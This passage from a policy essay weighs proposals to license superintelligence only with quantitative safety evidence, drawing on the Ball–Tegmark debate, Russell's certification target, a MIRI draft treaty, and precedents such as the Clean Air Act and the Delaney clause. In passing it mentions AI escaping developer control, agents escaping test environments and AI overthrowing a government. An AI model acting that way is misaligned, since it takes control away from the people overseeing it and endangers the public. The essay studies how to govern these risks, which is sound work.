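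In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about global problems, Ball said regulation "invites path dependency", meaning early rules limit later choices. His example in the debate was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges medicines by their average effect on large groups of patients. Researchers now think each person's cancer is different and may need its own treatment, but the organisations that run large trials have an interest in keeping them. Ball wanted to reform the FDA rather than abolish it.

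Tegmark agreed that people had learned from their mistakes with fire and cars, but argued that some technologies are so powerful that even one mistake is too many. He said that nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb and pay compensation for any damage afterwards, and that he could not start plutonium research in his university laboratory just by promising to be careful.

Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with a pandemic or human extinction, and that governments should sometimes act to prevent such risks. But he wanted them to regulate physical bottlenecks rather than models, for instance by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening is a sensible defence against biological weapons, but it would do little about an AI that escapes its developer's control.

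Ball has changed his mind in response to evidence before. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Later that year OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and he concluded from its results in biology and hacking that the dangers had grown. He then supported SB 53.

In The Cognitive Revolution's fuller transcript, *Superintelligence*, he told Tegmark he would be willing to make a test a standard if someone could write a practical one with an acceptable threshold and enough credible people supported it. He thought the companies would probably run the test even without a law.

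Ball's offer has the same problem as Tegmark's rule, since nobody has a test that would show that loss of control is sufficiently unlikely. Until someone finds one, Ball would let companies continue, while Tegmark would make them wait.

Tegmark accepted that consequence. He said "nobody would be able to make a safety case yet" for superintelligence, and that waiting 20 years to do it properly would be far better than failing. He expected other AI to flourish, because he would sort systems into classes as regulators do with medicines, with few requirements for translation software and many more for AI that designs DNA.

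His rule is therefore a de facto ban on superintelligence for now, as he intends. Whether it would also ban other systems depends on how the regulator classifies them. Ball's problem of definition would remain, because the regulator would have to decide which models are capable enough to need the strictest evidence, and companies already struggle to measure such broad abilities.

### How much depends on the odds of disaster?

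Shapira asked both men how likely an extinction-scale catastrophe would be if governments added no further regulation. Ball said about 0.01 percent, although The Cognitive Revolution notes that he later said he had made the figure up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90 percent. Shapira concluded that their policies followed from these numbers, and that they would have proposed much the same thing if both had said 25 percent.

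That is only partly right. The question covered about ten years, so Ball's figure works out to one in 100,000 per year, which is 1,000 times Russell's limit. If that limit were law, even a regulator who shared Ball's optimism would have to stop companies from building superintelligence. Ball must therefore also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or about who should have to prove what.

The low estimate reflects Ball's view of what superintelligence could do. He told 80,000 Hours that intelligence alone cannot solve some problems, and that an AI seeking power would probably do better by creating wealth than by using force. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to a later essay of his, objects that an AI would not need almost magical abilities to be dangerous, since it could engineer a biological weapon without being able to derive relativity from a falling apple. This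 is a fair reply to the claim about abilities, but it does not address Ball's point about motives.

### Monopoly, capture and foreign rivals

Ball first reacted to the October statement by objecting to the power it would give governments. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his argument that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it, so a conditional ban would require a "sanctioned venue and institution" to build it in. In his view, a group of governments, which already have armies and police, would then control the most powerful technology ever made, which he called "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

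In the debate, he said he feared tyranny more than losing a technological race to China. He pictured a small group in control of AI, a middle class living off legal privileges and a large underclass with little control over their own lives. He thought licensing would make this more likely.

The monopoly objection is strong against a ban with an exemption for one official project. A numerical target doesn't create such a project, because any company that meets the target may go ahead. But a target could still produce a monopoly if only one company could afford to gather the evidence, or if a government exempted its own military laboratories. Having no rule could also concentrate power in whichever company builds superintelligence first. Tegmark said some people had backed the statement for that reason.

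Ball worried that people whose livelihoods AI threatens could bend a regulator to their own purposes, a problem known as regulatory capture. He said that if nine judges voted on whether GPT-7 would take over the world, they would unanimously say no. But a panel that included trade unions and considered effects on the economy might block the same model to protect jobs.

Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He suggested starting with "one very light requirement". Before launch, a company would have to make a good quantitative case that its AI will not overthrow the US government. This would keep job losses out of the decision. The requirement is light only in being short, since Tegmark thinks nobody could yet meet it for superintelligence.

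The other possible beneficiaries are the leading AI companies. After Anthropic warned about the dangers of AI in September 2026, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urged governments to take the warning seriously but not to let it become a cover for entrenching American laboratories. Complicated rules often favour large companies, which can afford more lawyers, but a target that nobody can meet also stops the largest companies from releasing their next models. It would protect them if the law exempted models already on sale, since no newcomer could then catch up.

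Ball said that the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down while its foreign rivals did not. Tegmark distinguished two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military strength by building AI tools they can control. In the other, which he called a "suicide race", they compete to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He was confident that China's leaders would forbid any technology that might overthrow them, but his main evidence was Elon Musk's account of a 2023 meeting with Chinese officials.

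Even advocates of a halt think that one country acting alone would achieve little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Company leaders face the same problem. Russell, quoted by Gardels, names Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as two who would stop only if everyone else did.

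The competition objection is therefore a good reason to seek an international target. A national target could keep unproven foreign models off the domestic market, much as the FAA certifies foreign aircraft, but it would not prevent a foreign laboratory from losing control of a model.

### Russell's giant birds

Russell thinks only the companies are to blame if they can't meet the target. In his 2024 talk, he said the industry usually argues against regulation by saying that it can't make high-confidence statements about safety, so a rule requiring them would let China take over the world. He replied that this is "not the human race's problem", because the companies chose the technology.

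To illustrate this, Russell imagined that people had abandoned the Wright brothers' aeroplane and bred larger and larger birds instead. Once their wings spanned 150 to 200 feet, the birds could carry passengers, and most of the investment went to the breeders. When the breeders applied for certification, the FAA pointed out that in every test the birds had eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. It told the breeders to return when they could prove the birds safe with very high probability. The breeders persuaded Congress to abolish the rules instead.

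The analogy partly fits frontier models, because in training, developers select for good results without designing the mechanism that produces them, much as breeders do. Few people would call the FAA's answer a ban on flying, and a regulator has no duty to lower its standard when an industry picks a method that can't meet it.

The story is less convincing about alternatives. The breeders could have gone back to the aeroplane, which had already flown, but Russell has no equivalent to offer AI companies, since assistance games are not close to replacing today's chatbots. The FAA in the story also had good evidence that the birds were dangerous, whereas nobody has seen an AI cause a catastrophe. And people rode horses for thousands of years without proof that they were safe. They learned from experience which to trust, as Ball would recommend, and could do so because a bad horse hurts only a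 few people.

The analogy therefore answers the complaint that the target is unfair to companies, but not the complaint that it would stop progress towards superintelligence for an unknown time. For the meantime, Russell suggests a "formal oracle", an AI whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. It could state only what follows from the information people gave it, so it could not lie, and he expects it would be reasonably easy to prove safe. He also told Handelsblatt that many of AI's promised benefits do not require AGI, and cited the systems that predict protein shapes. If he is right, people would give up less by waiting than it seems, though they would still go without whatever only a more general AI could achieve.

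### Those who want a stop and those who want a number

Two other campaign groups want development to stop whether or not anyone sets a target, and neither asks developers to calculate a probability. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, says that human extinction is the expected result if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the website of a campaign supported by more than 125 British lawmakers, calls for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence.

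Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that shows what a deliberate stop would involve. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so companies could not train another like it. People could keep using existing models.

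The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, because these make a model of a given size more capable. Inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 leading AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025). Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They expect the halt to last decades if necessary.

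This plan is easier to enforce than Russell's target, because inspectors can count chips and operations but cannot observe a probability. It also prohibits more, since it would stop a developer from training a large model that poses no danger. A numerical target would allow the developer to train that model if it could prove the model was safe.

When Amodei published a letter in September 2026 calling on companies to "pace the frontier", Russell argued for certification instead. Amodei compared his idea to a safety car in motor racing, which slows all the drivers without stopping the race. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose title means "Certify, don't slow down", gives Russell's reply that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and received a certificate, even if that takes more than a year. He compared Amodei's approach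 to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year in the hope that there would be time to finish testing it.

Russell would therefore accept fast progress if the evidence came quickly and a long halt if it did not. Tegmark is closer to the campaigners, since he organised the call for a prohibition and is content to wait 20 years. But he too says companies may proceed once they can show they will keep control.

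Some of their allies would not accept any safety figure. Tegmark said in the debate that some religious leaders signed the October statement because they thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, and that other supporters feared a world in which workers depend on handouts. If a developer proved that its superintelligence had less than a one-in-100-million chance of causing extinction, Russell's rule would let the developer proceed, but many of the people who signed the statement with him would still want to stop it.

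## Earlier rules that set limits industry could not yet meet

Making Russell's target law might push companies to find a way to meet it, even if nobody can today. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on exhaust fumes that no car on sale could meet, and within 11 years new cars met most of them. Other strict rules led to exemptions, lawsuits or years of delay.

### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

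By 1970 Congress was dissatisfied with progress on car pollution, so it wrote limits, deadlines and an enforcement programme into the law itself. New cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models by 1976, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by the trade association MECA. *Milestones*, by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. In the early 1950s a typical new car had emitted nearly 13 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, according to the EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*.

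Congress passed the emissions cuts even though carmakers said they could not achieve them and Ford issued what Resilience calls a "dire warning". John German, a former EPA official, told the motoring publication Hagerty that the government had required technology "that nobody knew how to do at the time". Power plants, by contrast, could clean their exhaust with equipment already on the market.

The carmakers lobbied for a delay while they and their suppliers worked on the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The industry had less far to go than the EPA implies when it lists catalysts among technologies that were unknown in 1970. The engineer Eugène Houdry had patented a converter for car exhausts in the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts that Engelhard, a supplier,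 found that converters would survive with unleaded petrol. The EPA then ordered filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from January 1975, which carmakers could not have arranged by themselves.

The first converters went into cars in 1975 and cut emissions substantially, but not to the full limits. Carmakers got an extra year after a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Congress later moved the deadline to 1981 and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1 gram per mile. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, with better catalysts controlled by oxygen sensors and on-board computers. That was six years after the original deadline for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. People could buy new cars throughout, but each extension led to more smog.

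The EPA also reports that the United States phased out the most damaging ozone-destroying chemicals four to six years sooner than planned in 1990, and that this cost 30 percent less than predicted. The EPA is not a neutral source on its own successes, but these cases are still good evidence that industry can sometimes meet a limit it seemed unable to meet when the law passed.

### The Delaney clause

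In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred the FDA from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the amount. The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) recounts that the FDA had allowed small quantities of a cancer-causing pesticide, Aramite, in food, and that Congressman James Delaney wanted that door "slammed shut and locked". Scientists told Congress they could not determine a safe dose. In 1960 Congress passed a similar clause for colourings.

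The Delaney Clause became stricter without a change in wording, because chemists got better at finding traces of chemicals. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, explains that until 1955 laboratories usually reported less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide as zero. Between 1930 and 1979, the smallest measurable amounts fell by a factor of up to ten million. When FDA researchers surveyed 120 foods in the early 1980s, they found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of which the methods of 1955 would probably have missed. Researchers were also testing more substances to see whether they caused cancer. According to a cosmetics trade group, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958, and by 1978 they knew of 37, as well as more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

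The FDA responded mostly by finding reasons not to apply the clause. By 1988 the agency had used the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. It never explained why the clause did not cover peanut butter containing aflatoxins, poisons from mould that probably cause liver cancer.

Congress created an exception in 1962 for drugs given to livestock, provided that an approved test found "no residue" in the meat. No test can detect every molecule, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive a test should be. In 1973 it proposed requiring tests that could detect any residue posing a lifetime cancer risk above one in 100 million. In 1977 it relaxed this to one in a million and said the change would not significantly compromise public health. The 1973 figure is for one person's lifetime risk of cancer, whereas Russell's similar figure is for everyone's yearly risk of extinction.

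A later legal opinion limited this use of risk figures. In *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the FDA could not call meat free of residue once a test had found some, even if the risk was insignificant. But the FDA did not have to adopt a more sensitive test when one became available, so the drug's maker had little reason to invent one.

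In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, a popular sweetener, after a Canadian study found that it caused cancer in male rats. The estimated risk to people was about one in 10,000. Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested, and Congress blocked the ban for two years. Congress had renewed the block four times by 1988, but it left the clause in place for everything else. Merrill, who was the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977, concludes that officials learned that some ingredients were too important to ban and that Congress was unlikely to fix the general rule.

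In 1986 the FDA tried to extend the one-in-a-million limit to colourings. It approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, with estimated lifetime cancer risks of at most one in 19 billion and one in nine million. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that these risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxins every 250 days would be nine times as risky as the more dangerous dye. But the court ruled, "with some reluctance", that Congress had made no exception for trivial risks and only Congress could add one. The court added that the clause could make products less safe, because a manufacturer might replace a dye that had a tiny cancer risk with one more poisonous in other ways.

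The EPA lost a similar case. In 1988 it had decided to allow four cancer-causing pesticides in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the decision in 1992 and again left any change in the law to Congress.

In August 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause, as Cross describes in *The Consequences of Consensus*. The new standard is a "reasonable certainty of no harm". The environmental campaign group EWG notes in *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* that regulators have long interpreted this phrase as a one-in-a-million risk.

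The ban is still absolute for colourings. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food "as a matter of law", because the dye had caused cancer in male rats at high doses. AJMC's *FDA Bans Red No. 3 Artificial Dye in Food, Ingested Drugs* (2025) reports no evidence of a risk to people. The main part of the order takes effect in January 2027.

### Europe's undeclared moratorium on modified crops

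European officials stopped approving genetically modified crops without passing a law against them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. They argued that the European Union had applied a moratorium since October 1998, as ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains. The EU denied that any moratorium existed.

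A WTO panel disagreed in a report published on 29 September 2006. The US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* gives the panel's dates for the moratorium as June 1999 to August 2003. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the panel called the moratorium general because it applied to every application pending in August 2003, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. Five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals through their actions or omissions.

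The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision that broke WTO rules by causing "undue delay", which it found for 24 of 27 pending products. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, an advocacy group's briefing on the interim ruling, stresses that countries could still pass strict laws on modified crops and reject individual applications.

IISD, a research institute, reports that the moratorium ended in 2004, when Bt-11 sweet maize was approved, so the panel made no recommendation about the moratorium. Neither side appealed, and the WTO adopted the panel's report on 21 November 2006, according to Japan's agricultural policy research institute.

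The panel also ruled against six countries that had banned crops the EU had approved. The EU's scientific committee had reviewed the countries' evidence and found no risk. Companies could therefore meet the scientific standard and still be unable to sell their crops, which is a different problem from a limit that industry is technically unable to meet.

### Did safety goals stop American reactors?

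The NRC's safety goals cannot have brought American nuclear power to a halt, because the industry had already collapsed when the goals were introduced. The goals date from 1986, or 1983 in their trial version. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) found that utilities bought all the commercial reactors in the existing American fleet between 1963 and 1975. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, described nuclear power as an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider".

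Weak demand and a shortage of money came first. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974. They no longer expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly, and some were in financial trouble. Nuclear plants were obvious projects to cut because they were expensive and slow to build. Utilities had also ordered many of them with little idea of the price, since the first commercial plants were not finished until 1968 and 1969.

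Changing rules then made the remaining projects slower and more expensive. Brookings' *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* reports that plants took an average of seven years to enter service before 1979 and 12 by 1990. By one estimate, up to 60 percent of the capital cost of plants finished after 1979 came from standards introduced after that year's Three Mile Island accident. AIER (2026), a free-market institute, puts much of the blame on regulators but also criticises subsidies that encouraged untried designs and ever-larger plants. The criticisms of regulation concern requirements that changed during construction, which is a different burden from a fixed numerical goal.

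The Three Mile Island accident probably made the decline in American reactor building deeper and longer, but it did not start the decline. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* notes that no new construction began between 1977 and 2013, and utilities were deferring reactors more than four years before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet by turning the public against nuclear power.

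### When an unmet limit leads to invention

The table compares the four cases. The safety goals for reactors came too late to show whether a numerical limit helps or hinders an industry.

| Rule | Can anyone measure compliance? | Was there a technical route? | Could the deadline or limit move? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car emissions, 1970 | Yes, in grams per mile | Yes, with unleaded petrol | Yes, Congress and the courts allowed more time | New cars complied by 1981 |
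| Delaney clause, 1958 | No test can show that a trace is zero | Only a different ingredient | Only if Congress changed the law | Few bans and many exceptions |
| EU crop approvals, 1999–2003 | Yes, but officials withheld decisions | Yes, the crops already existed | There was no fixed end date | Approvals stopped until 2004 |
| US reactor goals, 1986 | Only by calculation | Yes, by calculation operating plants met the benchmark | Yes, they were policy rather than law | Orders had already stopped |

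A limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would be much harder to work towards than a limit on exhaust fumes. Carmakers could test each new design and measure how far its emissions were above the limit. An AI developer could spend years on safety research without knowing whether the risk had fallen to one in a million or one in 100 million. Nobody has a safety method for general-purpose agents comparable to Houdry's converter, which worked in principle and had one known obstacle.

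Carmakers could also keep selling cars that did not yet comply. Russell's rule would not let AI companies sell noncompliant systems, so they would have a strong reason both to look for a way to comply and to lobby for exemptions. If saccharin is any guide, Congress would be especially reluctant to ban a system many people already relied on.

For failures that testers can count, such as agents escaping from their test environments, a regulator could follow the Clean Air Act by setting a limit slightly beyond what companies can achieve now, giving them a few years to meet it, and then tightening it. This would be a poor way to limit the risk of extinction, because each extension of the deadline would expose everyone to that risk for longer.

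The history of the Delaney clause is a good reason not to write Russell's suggestion of zero acceptable risk into law. The FDA spent decades trying to replace zero with a small number, and the courts would not let it. Europe's moratorium suggests that if governments license AI, the law should require the regulator to decide each application by a fixed date and give reasons. A developer could then tell whether its evidence was inadequate or the regulator was avoiding a decision.
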